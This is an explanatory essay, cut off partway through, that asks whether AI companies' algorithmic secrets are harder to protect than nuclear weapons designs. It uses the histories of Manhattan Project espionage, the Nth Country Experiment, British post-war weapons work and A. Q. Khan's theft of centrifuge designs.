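# Why algorithmic AI secrets may be harder to protect than nuclear weapons design

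## What the comparison claims and what is being protected

An algorithmic secret is a confidential method for building or running an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Until a few years ago, AI researchers published nearly all such methods. Leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, now keep their best methods secret, and writers on AI and national security have started to compare these methods with the design of the atomic bomb.

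Most writers who compare AI secrets to nuclear weapons designs do so to argue for better security. The comparison can also support a more pessimistic claim, that AI secrets are harder to protect. A state that stole a bomb design still had to make plutonium or highly enriched uranium. But some AI methods can be explained in a short conversation, and the listener may already work for a company that has the chips to use them. This matters for proposals that the United States lead a project with allied governments to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any economically useful task a person can do. If AI secrets spread that easily, every British or Japanese official with access adds to the risk of a leak.

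### How companies make an AI model

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of words, the weights give good predictions. A second phase, called post-training, trains the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. Running the finished model is called inference.

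Training an AI model takes data (the text and other material the model learns from), compute (processing power from specialised chips in large data centres) and methods for combining the two. It produces a file of weights. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a May 2025 article in AI Frontiers, says such files are terabytes in size and trivial to copy for anyone with unrestricted access to them.

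For the methods, the most careful definition comes from Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in July. An algorithmic insight, in their sense, is a novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. They sort insights by the stage at which they help:

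- Training insights improve the model before or during training. The transformer, the network design behind most current language models, is one. Others are better ways of cleaning data at scale, and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data.
- Post-training insights add abilities to a model that already exists, usually at low cost. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the sort they prefer.
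- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits. Chain of thought has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

The definition excludes weights, raw data and compute. It also excludes common knowledge such as backpropagation, the procedure that works out which way to shift each weight, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. A new way of cleaning data counts as an insight even though the cleaned data do not, and someone who steals the weights can sometimes work out part of the method that produced them.

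*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on American free-speech law, draws the same line between weights and methods. Weights are trillions of parameters that instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. Training algorithms, by contrast, are text that engineers write, read and argue about, and many of them resemble what graduate courses teach. The paper concludes that the First Amendment probably protects such algorithms, though less clearly in a company than in a university, and that a law classifying AI research would run into the courts' strong presumption against banning speech in advance. This is one legal obstacle to classifying AI methods the way the US classifies weapons data. Methods are also harder to protect in practice, because people can share an insight in conversation, while weights are far too large to pass on that way.

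An insight is valuable largely because it saves compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute required to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips can do roughly 2.8 times as much after a year. Developers have also been increasing the physical compute in their largest training runs about fivefold a year. Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, has therefore grown around fourteenfold a year.

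### What a fission weapon needs

A fission weapon gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. Each split releases neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. If enough of the right material is close enough together, this chain reaction grows explosively in a tiny fraction of a second. Very few materials can sustain such a reaction, and uranium-238, which makes up more than 99 per cent of natural uranium, is not one of them. A state therefore has to separate out the rare uranium-235 to produce highly enriched uranium, or make plutonium in a reactor and extract it chemically. Either route takes a large industrial plant. The state also needs a design that brings the material together fast enough that the weapon does not blow itself apart before releasing most of its energy.

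Governments have built their nuclear controls around fissile material. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) explains that outsiders can hardly see the last stages of assembling a weapon, so monitoring has long concentrated on the production of this material, both as a constraint and as a warning sign. The warning is imperfect, as inspectors found in 1991 when they learned that Iraq had been running an extensive secret programme.

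The nuclear analogy usually pairs the bomb's design with algorithmic insights, the finished bomb with model weights, and fissile material with chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international institutions to govern AI, likens training a model to enriching uranium because both require an input that is hard to produce and that governments could regulate. The match between chips and fissile material is loose, because a bomb uses up its plutonium, whereas a chip can be reused after a training run. In that respect, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself.

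### Two meanings of "protect"

Protecting a secret can mean protecting the information, by stopping people from learning it, or protecting the capability, by stopping those who have learned it from using it. The tools for protecting information are background checks, locked rooms and compartmentalization, which divides a secret so that each person sees only the part their work requires. Protecting capability relies on export controls, inspections and anything else that keeps the necessary materials from people who should not have them.

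A government can fail to keep information secret and still keep a rival from gaining the capability. For example, a state with good bomb drawings but no plutonium has the information but can't build the bomb. A rival can also gain the capability without a leak, by discovering the same thing independently.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the second kind of protection exists for AI, because a stolen training recipe helps only someone who has the compute, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief without them could still sell the recipe to somebody better equipped. In their example, a rival that obtained RLHF before its inventors published it would not have had a model to deploy, but could have made every language model it trained from then on more useful. Someone who steals a model's weights, by contrast, can run that one model immediately, given the hardware, but has not necessarily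 learned how to build the next one.

The claim that AI secrets are harder to protect than bomb designs can be about information or about capability. If it is only about information, the nuclear standard is not high, because Soviet spies stole the plutonium bomb's design from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built it. The more interesting claim, about capability, is that the bomb had a second line of defence after the information leaked and that AI has a much weaker one.

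### Who has made the comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the comparison most loudly in his June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness. He argued that the secrets behind AGI would soon be America's most important defence secrets, and ranked them with bomber blueprints and "nuclear secrets". By his account, thousands of people at the AI companies had access to the most important ones, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers, and a foreign company could hire one of them. He predicted that the key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders can hardly check the forecast, because copying an idea takes nothing away from the company that had it.

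Aschenbrenner's nuclear evidence comes from before the bomb existed. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and most of them resisted. Niels Bohr held that secrecy had no place in physics. In the autumn of 1940 Enrico Fermi finished new measurements of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons. They suggested that graphite could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so that a reactor can run. When Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, Fermi lost his temper but reluctantly agreed. A few months later Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured the same property and got it wrong. With no published figure to check against, the German project turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner considers this the mistake that doomed the project, but that is a strong claim, because the project also had far less money and industry behind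 it than the American one.

The graphite story counts against the idea that AI secrets are uniquely small. Fermi's secret was a measurement he could have passed on in one sentence, and it stayed secret because a handful of people agreed not to publish. Aschenbrenner does not argue from fissile material, and he thinks AI secrets are "defensible". He reasons that perhaps only dozens of people at a company need the details to implement a given breakthrough, and an employer can vet and watch dozens. He points to quantitative trading firms, where an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet these firms mostly keep their secrets.

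The often-quoted line about how small these secrets can be comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", and said that people were surely trying to steal them and might be succeeding. The figure is plausible, since Amodei put the cost of training in the billions of dollars, and a change that saves a tenth of a billion-dollar run is worth $100 million the first time anyone uses it. He was asking for government help with security, so he had a reason to stress the danger, although a chief executive also gains little by admitting that spies may be getting through. He did not mention nuclear secrets in this connection, and his remark is evidence only that some insights are compact.

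Others have looked to the Manhattan Project for lessons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, suggests studying how the project kept its information secure, and judges that protection for algorithmic secrets is probably more neglected than protection for weights. AI Frontiers asks what a Manhattan Project for AI would look like and calls insiders the leakiest part of any such effort. Its main concern is weights, though, and it quotes RAND researcher Sella Nevo's point that most staff at an AI company do not need to read the full weights of the best model, so the harshest rules would fall on small groups. Insights are harder to confine because they exist in conversations and documents as well as in code. In RAND's 2026 study of insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo, therefore expect that guarding them against strong adversaries would restrict ordinary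 daily work more broadly than guarding a file does.

### The argument, step by step

None of these writers sets out the whole case that AI secrets are harder to protect. Put together from their pieces, it runs like this:

1. Material shielded the bomb. Even after the design had leaked, nobody could build a weapon without fissile material.
2. AI insights are compact. Some take only a few lines of code or a few minutes of talk to pass on.
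3. The people who carry them are mobile. They change employers often and take what they know with them.
4. Chips are a weaker barrier than fissile material. Many organisations already own them, and a better algorithm partly makes up for having fewer.
5. Therefore each participant added to an AI project is more dangerous than one added to a nuclear weapons project.

"More dangerous" in the conclusion mixes the chance that a person leaks something with the harm if they do. Compactness and mobility raise the chance. The comparison between chips and fissile material is about the harm. Without that comparison, the argument shows only that AI secrets get out easily, which was also true of some nuclear secrets.

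The premise about chips therefore needs the most scrutiny, and informed people disagree about it. Aschenbrenner estimated that export controls on chips raise Chinese companies' compute costs perhaps threefold, while American companies leak algorithmic improvements worth about the same factor. If he is right, stolen insights can offset the export controls. Amodei argued at the Council on Foreign Relations that more chips still produce a better model however efficient the algorithms become, so denying chips to a rival matters more as methods improve. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that chips may be easier to police than nuclear goods, because each of the sensitive nuclear goods it counts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

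The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the premises. The secret must stay valuable long enough for a leak to matter, and the new participant must see a usable part of it. A foreign official who checks safety results but never learns how the developers trained the model has little of value to leak.

### The rival claim

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note its author describes as work in progress, cautiously supports the conclusion about added participants. It proposes a project whose founding members would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It lists the larger number of actors, "which could make infosecurity harder", among the drawbacks compared with a US-only project, but does not estimate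 how much harder.

One possible reply is that the amount is close to zero, because the companies already leak nearly everything. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, has said, without giving proof, that he assumes the American AI companies are "fully penetrated" and that China downloads their research every night. If that were true, a British official with access could hardly make things worse.

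A little arithmetic shows how the two positions fit together. Suppose a secret has a probability *p* of reaching a rival state anyway, and a new participant would leak it, independently, with probability *q*. Adding that person raises the chance of a leak by (1 − *p*) × *q*. Take *q* as 5 per cent, a number invented for the example. If the secret already has a 90 per cent chance of getting out, the newcomer adds half a percentage point. If the existing chance is 10 per cent, the same newcomer adds four and a half points, nine times as much. (The sum leaves out timing, and a leak that comes a year earlier can do harm even if the secret would have got out eventually.)

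The premises about compactness and mobility could all be correct, making *q* large, and allies could still add very little because *p* is even larger. This reply is strongest for companies with poor security. A government-led AGI project would presumably try to fix that security before admitting anyone, and the better it succeeded, the more each additional ally would matter.

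## Why the bomb stayed hard to build after its design had leaked

On 2 June 1945, in Santa Fe, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Americans first tested that bomb six weeks later. The Soviet Union exploded its own copy on 29 August 1949, more than four years after Fuchs passed on the design. The argument's first premise is that the difficulty of obtaining fissile material explains this delay and the longer delays of countries that tried later. This is mostly right, but making the material also required secret knowledge, and some of that leaked too.

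### What the money bought

The Manhattan Project spent most of its money on making fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium-235, cost $1.19 billion, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, cost $390 million. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed and assembled the bombs, cost $74 million, about 4 per cent of the total.

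In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein concludes from these figures that building the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Wellerstein thinks the lack of an industrial programme explains Germany's failure to build a bomb much better than any gap in the physicist Werner Heisenberg's understanding of chain reactions.

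Money is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Some of the world's best physicists worked at Los Alamos, and a country without such people could not have bought them for $74 million. The production bill was also high because nobody knew in advance which method would work, so the Americans built three uranium plants, each using a different process. The congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) that one process, gaseous diffusion, proved far superior and that the US had used it almost exclusively since the war. By the Brookings figures, the other two plants cost $493 million, about a quarter of the project's total. They helped make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, but a country starting in 1946 could have skipped them, and made its material more cheaply, if a spy had told it which process to pick.

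A bomb needs very little nuclear material compared with the size of the plants that make it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Allowing for losses during manufacture, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. In *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, George Moore (2025) quotes the common understanding that this is roughly enough for one weapon like the Nagasaki bomb.

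The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn its material into finished metal parts for a weapon. It allows 7 to 10 days if the country starts with plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal, and 3 to 12 months if it starts with low-enriched uranium, which most nuclear power stations use as fuel. Both estimates assume the country has already built and tested the rest of the weapon and practised the process with substitute metals. The inspectors therefore plan as if any country might already have a working design.

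### A bomb from the library

In the spring of 1964, the laboratory at Livermore, California, one of two that designed America's nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists to design a bomb without using any secrets. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after American officials' name for the unknown country they worried would get nuclear weapons next.

The two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), they had little or no experience of nuclear physics. They could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified technical help, including computer time. The committee overseeing them required all communication to be in writing, so that no weapons designer could give away an answer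 through a facial expression.

The National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified American documents, has released more of the surviving papers. The papers show that the team finished its final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson later recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the laboratory's report, had told him the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. It would have been too big for a missile but small enough for a truck or an aircraft. The team had turned down an easier design, partly because the harder one was a more appealing problem. Two reviewers noted that this choice was logical for a scientist, but that a real Nth country's government might have preferred quick results.

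Plutonium was "the major expense" in the project's estimates. The reactor and processing plants would have cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Running them would also have taken several hundred people, compared with three for the design.

Nobody built the bomb, so we have only the judgement of Livermore's experts on whether it would have worked. The team also had advantages that no country had in 1945: the knowledge that a bomb was possible, two decades of published work on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and the laboratory's computers. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that stolen blueprints would convey less than people supposed, because understanding is much harder to pass on than documents. Historians call this kind of understanding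 tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing the work. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a capable country could design a bomb unaided by the late 1960s, but weaker evidence about what Soviet physicists could have done in 1946.

A dispute in 1979 tested the value of design secrets for a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The government asked a court to stop The Progressive, a small monthly magazine, from publishing an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Morland and the magazine replied that a diligent reader could already find everything in the article. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin disagreed in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), saying it could not find some of the article's concepts in public sources.

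The judge, Robert Warren, still doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a country would also need "a large, sophisticated industrial capability" and a group of resourceful scientists. He stopped publication anyway, because the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get its weapon sooner. When the defendants argued that other countries would eventually build the weapon, he answered that how long they took could be very important.

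The government dropped its case for the ban after the information had appeared elsewhere, according to EBSCO's summary, and The Progressive ran the article in November 1979. Warren had noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one. In the 47 years since his ruling, only two more countries, India and North Korea, have claimed to have tested one, and many outside experts doubt India's claim. Publication plainly did not put the bomb within everyone's reach, though this does not prove that the article was harmless, since few countries have tried to build one.

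### Who leaked, and how they got in

According to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, Soviet intelligence probably first heard of a bomb project from Britain, where it had sources in the atomic programme. In August 1943 the Quebec Agreement between the American, British and Canadian leaders brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project. Other British scientists worked with Canadian colleagues on reactors, first in Montreal and then at Chalk River, Ontario. Three people on the Joint Committee's list of betrayers joined the work through these allied arrangements.

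Fuchs did the most damage of the three. He was a German Communist who had fled the Nazis to Britain, where he joined the bomb project and offered what he knew to the Soviet Union. He came to America with the British mission. The British certified that he could be trusted, and the Joint Committee found that the Manhattan Project had accepted this "without further inquiry". A February 1950 newspaper report, *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information*, adds that J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), complained to Congress that the project's authorities had not told him about Fuchs at the time.

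In 1944 Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion in New York, where he was one of three Britons with complete access to Columbia University's research on it. He moved to Los Alamos that August and stayed until June 1946. He therefore learned both how to make uranium-235 and how to build a bomb, and he passed on extensive written data about both. The rules that limited most workers to one part of the project did little to restrict him. He also knew what Los Alamos scientists were thinking about the hydrogen bomb.

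Back in England, Fuchs headed theoretical physics at Harwell, the main British atomic laboratory, and kept spying. In November 1947 he returned to the United States for a conference on which wartime secrets to declassify. The US Atomic Energy Commission had cleared him that month, and the FBI later found no record that the commission had asked for a check on his name. His name had also been in a notebook among papers from a Canadian spy case, but according to Time's *Worse Than Murder*, four years passed before anyone made the connection. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950.

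Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, joined the atomic project at Cambridge in 1942 and moved to Montreal in January 1943. From there he visited the project's Chicago laboratory three times, and he learned about some of the problems engineers had solved in building the plutonium reactors at Hanford. He gave a Soviet officer small samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, and confessed to writing a general report on atomic energy as he knew it. The uranium-235 sample weighed 162 micrograms, so it was valuable for what Soviet scientists could learn from it. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with documents that led the British to May.

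Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist who later became a British citizen, worked on the same Canadian team and helped with its reactor at Chalk River. In September 1950 he fled to the Soviet Union. The Joint Committee had no proof that he had spied, but it still ranked him second to Fuchs, reasoning that the Soviets now had everything he remembered and a first-rate physicist as well.

Ted Hall, an American who had come from Harvard at 18, was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. In the autumn of 1944 he approached a Soviet representative in New York and volunteered to spy. He was a Communist, and according to Soviet intelligence files he said that the Soviet Union was "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". He passed on information about the plutonium bomb and uranium separation. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, because its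 best evidence came from decrypted Soviet cables that it wanted to keep secret.

The US Army sent David Greenglass to Los Alamos as a machinist in the summer of 1944. He made moulds for the bomb's conventional explosives and later ran a machine shop. He testified that his sister and brother-in-law, Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, helped to recruit him as a spy. He supplied sketches, a written explanation of the bomb and a list of Los Alamos staff who might also be willing to spy. Greenglass was not a scientist and did not need to understand the whole weapon for his work. But the Joint Committee concluded that he had learned far more than his duties required, including mechanical details that a theorist such as Fuchs might have lacked.

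George Koval also entered the bomb project through the army. He was born in Iowa, moved to the Soviet Union with his parents in 1932, took a chemistry degree in Moscow and returned to America in 1940 as an agent of Soviet military intelligence. The army drafted him, sent him to college for technical training and posted him to Oak Ridge in 1944. He checked radiation levels there, which took him into buildings all over the site. In 1945 he moved to Dayton, Ohio, where the project made polonium for the bomb's trigger. The Russian government revealed his role only in 2007, and credited him with information that Soviet engineers had used in making their own trigger. It may have overstated his contribution, since governments like to praise their spies.

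The Joint Committee's 1951 list named only one American with direct access to atomic secrets, Greenglass, so its report made the leaks look more like a British problem than they were. Adding Hall and Koval brings the list to six spies, three from the American side and three from the allied channels. Lesser-known Americans also spied, such as Russell McNutt, who supplied plans of the Oak Ridge plant.

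The allied contingent was much smaller, though. The British mission at Los Alamos had about two dozen members, and one of them, Fuchs, was a spy, a rate of about 4 per cent. About two thousand Americans worked there at a time, and at least three were spies (Hall, Greenglass and Oscar Seborer), a rate below 0.2 per cent. One British spy is far too few to show that Britons were more likely to leak, but Fuchs's case does show how much harm a single ally could do if the project gave him wide access and nobody checked him again.

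A determined investigator might have uncovered each of these spies' pasts. Fuchs had been a Communist activist in Germany, Hall had organised workers as a student, Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16, and Koval had spent eight years in the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, which draws lessons for AI from the wartime spies, attributes the failure partly to competition for talent, since the project could not be choosy about scientists during a world war. Several agencies also shared responsibility for catching spies, and the project's leaders worried more about scrutiny from Congress than about espionage.

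### Why Moscow wanted the design twice

The Soviet leaders had good reason to distrust the design Fuchs gave them. An American agent could have planted a false design, and following it might have wasted years. The scientists in charge also had reason to believe they would be killed if they failed. Hall and Fuchs each described the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other. When their accounts agreed, the Soviets could be much more confident that the design was real.

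A second leak of the same secret can therefore be very useful to the recipient, even when it contains little new information. As an invented example, suppose that a report has a 70 per cent chance of being genuine, and that a second, independent report is certain to agree with it if it is genuine but has only a 10 per cent chance of agreeing if it is false. If the two agree, the chance that the first is genuine rises to about 96 per cent (0.7 divided by 0.73). So even if Hall would have leaked the design anyway, the British mission made the leak worse by bringing in Fuchs, who also gave the fuller account.

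The US government published a good deal itself. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, known as the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and cared a great deal about secrecy, supported the release because tens of thousands of former employees would soon be talking to journalists, and an official account would make clear what they could and could not discuss. Officials also expected the Soviets to learn most of it anyway, and some thought that citizens of a democracy ought to know.

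The Smyth Report was strong on physics because the physics was not very secret. Wellerstein points out that scientists around the world already knew about chain reactions, critical mass and the basic ideas behind enrichment and reactors. The report left out the hard parts, which were the chemistry, the metallurgy and the engineering of the large plants. It still gave the Soviets a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for the thousands of engineers they drafted into the work. It also showed how much effort the project had needed and hinted at which approaches were promising.

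*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian Michael Gordin's judgement that Groves's critics were "more right than wrong". Groves thought mainly about the most advanced technical secrets, while his critics saw how much time a rival could save by knowing the general outline. The spies filled in many of the gaps that Smyth had deliberately left by sending the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, including a great deal on how to produce uranium and plutonium.

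### How much time the spies saved

The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Greenglass and May had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. It based this figure on a judgement that the American project would have been at least that much further along if the Americans had known early in the war what Moscow knew by the end of 1945. The committee could see very little of the Soviet programme, and it assumed that Pontecorvo's knowledge had reached Moscow.

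The historian David Holloway, author of *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from America, which would mean the intelligence saved about two or three years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* also concludes that spying most likely sped up the programme, but that the Soviets could have built a bomb without it in a few more years. Some historians think spying saved less time, because a shortage of uranium held the programme back whatever its scientists knew.

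Their reasoning is easier to follow if the work is divided into two tasks, designing the weapon and producing the plutonium. A country can test a bomb only when it has finished both:

Date of the test = the later of (date the design is ready, date the plutonium is ready)

A stolen design brings the test forward only if the country would otherwise have finished its own design after it had the plutonium. The first Soviet production reactor started up in June 1948, and the programme had enough plutonium for a bomb only around the middle of 1949. The test followed in August. The Soviet weapons laboratory had opened in 1946. If its physicists had needed three years to produce their own design, as the Livermore team did, they would have finished at about the time the plutonium was ready, and the stolen design would have saved almost no time. If they had needed five years, it would have saved about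 two. They tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, but by then they had learned from copying the American one, so that date does not show how long they would have needed without it.

Leaked information about production could also help the Soviets get plutonium sooner, and it may have been the more valuable part of what the spies supplied. The Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, which left the Soviets with poorer deposits. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that separating enough uranium-235 from such ore would have been slower and more expensive than making plutonium. But a plutonium bomb required a more complicated design, which the spies supplied. On this account, the leaked design weakened the control of materials because it made plutonium, the easier material to produce, usable in a bomb.

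The plutonium route also needed more than a hundred tonnes of uranium for the first production reactor. In 1945 Soviet search teams found about that much in occupied Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, estimated that this find saved about a year. The captured uranium may therefore have saved two-thirds as much time as the Joint Committee's minimum estimate for the secrets of four people.

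Even if the leaked design saved the Soviets only a year or two, that time could have mattered. The Korean War began in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet nuclear test, and historians still debate whether Stalin would have approved the North Korean invasion without a bomb of his own.

### An ally shut out

Britain is a useful comparison because it had learned about the bomb legally. Its scientists had worked on the design at Los Alamos, and one of them, William Penney, later led the British weapon programme. British leaders also believed that a September 1944 agreement between Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt promised continued cooperation after the war.

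Congress ended most of that cooperation with the Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946. People usually call it the McMahon Act, after Senator Brien McMahon, who later chaired the Joint Committee. It barred the US government from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country. Most members of Congress did not know about the wartime agreements. They did know about May, whose arrest earlier that year had strengthened the case for keeping secrets from everybody, Britain included. (They did not yet know about Fuchs, who had left Los Alamos only weeks before.)

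The cut-off stopped new information and material from reaching Britain, which had to build its own plants. British scientists still remembered what they had learned during the war, but Groves had kept them away from Hanford, so they knew more about the bomb than about the reactors that made its plutonium. The British government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb. Its first plutonium reactor, at Windscale in north-west England, started in October 1950 and the first plutonium followed early in 1952. Britain exploded its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

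Britain took five years and nine months from deciding to build a bomb to testing one, although some of its designers had helped build the original American bomb. The Soviet Union took about four years from the start of its all-out effort in August 1945. Britain was close to bankruptcy, while Stalin could order labour, much of it from prison camps, on a scale no democracy could match. Those differences in industrial effort seem to have mattered more than how each country obtained the design.

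All three countries tested their first plutonium bomb within months of having enough plutonium. This was partly because they planned to have the design ready when the plutonium was, but it still fits the view that the supply of material determined how soon they could test. The US restored full cooperation with Britain in 1958, after the British had shown that they could build both atomic and hydrogen bombs without it.

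### The man who stole the factory

Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft is harder to explain with the first premise, because he stole a way of making fissile material. *Fissile Materials Basics*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls enrichment the main barrier to producing weapons-usable uranium, since it means separating isotopes with very similar properties. A country that learns to enrich uranium has a way round the material bottleneck.

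In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together for nuclear power stations. Their company, Urenco, used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that need much less electricity than gaseous diffusion and fit into much smaller buildings. In May 1972 FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm and subcontractor for the Dutch partner, hired Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had just finished a doctorate in Belgium. He had only a limited clearance, but he visited Urenco's Dutch plant at Almelo soon after he started.

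India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. Khan then wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to help Pakistan build a bomb. That autumn he spent about two weeks at Almelo translating German documents on a newer centrifuge into Dutch, which required him to read them closely. A colleague became suspicious and reported him. In October 1975 FDO moved Khan away from centrifuge work, and in December he left for Pakistan and did not return.

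Khan took centrifuge designs to Pakistan and, just as usefully, knowledge of the companies that made the parts. Pakistan could not buy a complete enrichment plant, but it could order many components separately from European firms, and the export rules of the time covered few of them. It also had its own uranium mines. Pakistan enriched its first small amounts of uranium in 1978, and by most estimates it had enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s. Khan later said that China also gave Pakistan a weapon design and some highly enriched uranium. Pakistan tested its first bombs in May 1998.

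Fuchs had leaked this kind of knowledge before Khan did, and the Joint Committee called him "the great betrayer" of gaseous diffusion theory as well as of weapons data. Iraq built its secret uranium programme of the 1980s partly on an old Oak Ridge method that the US had largely declassified. But Khan's case is the clearest example of a country overcoming its lack of material through one employee's knowledge. Locking up fissile material would not have stopped him, because Pakistan did not need to steal any.

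Even with the stolen designs, Pakistan needed about ten years, a large staff, generous government funding and years of purchases abroad to enrich uranium. Western intelligence agencies noticed these purchases and sometimes blocked them. Khan had saved Pakistan a great deal of research, since Urenco's member countries had spent many years developing centrifuges, but Pakistan still had to build a working factory.

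From the late 1980s, A. Q. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Iran received drawings and parts in 1987 but did not enrich uranium with its own centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site, until 2006. Libya ordered components for thousands of machines and received a bomb design, but it had not enriched a useful amount of uranium when it gave up the programme in December 2003. It had money and drawings but too few engineers who could make the machines work.

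The US did not keep its bomb design secret for long. It lost the plutonium bomb design to two spies before testing it, published the outline of its project within a week of using a bomb, and later found that recent graduates could produce a credible design using a library. The ability to build a bomb stayed protected for longer because fissile material was hard to make. That difficulty delayed the Soviet Union and Britain by years and Pakistan by about a decade, and it stopped Libya altogether. The first premise is therefore true, but it describes a delay whose length depended on a country's industry and how much it knew about making the material. Chips would protect AI in the same way only if they were hard to buy and hard to learn to make.

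## How little information an algorithmic insight takes up

Soviet spies sent Moscow about 10,000 pages of technical material on the atomic bomb. The argument's second premise is that some AI methods worth stealing would fit on a single page. This is true of some of the most valuable methods AI companies have published. But other methods take up far more space, and some nuclear secrets would also have fit on one page.

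### What makes an insight easy to steal

In their study for RAND, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe insights by five properties, besides how long they stay valuable:

- Size is the amount of information in the insight. A new prompt format or a trick for tuning a model may take only a few sentences, which one person can memorise.
- Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. A small research team can keep some methods to itself, but engineers and IT staff have to know others in order to use them.
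- Medium is where the insight exists, such as in code, design documents, slides for managers or somebody's memory. A hacker can copy code, but a spy who wants what is in a researcher's memory has to get the researcher to talk.
- Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the finished product. A subtle training trick may leave no visible sign. Rivals quickly noticed and copied the idea of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.
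- Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, chips and tasks. It doesn't make theft easier, but it gives a thief more reason to try.

The same insight often exists in several of these forms at once, so even if a company secures its code, the people who wrote it can still reveal the insight.

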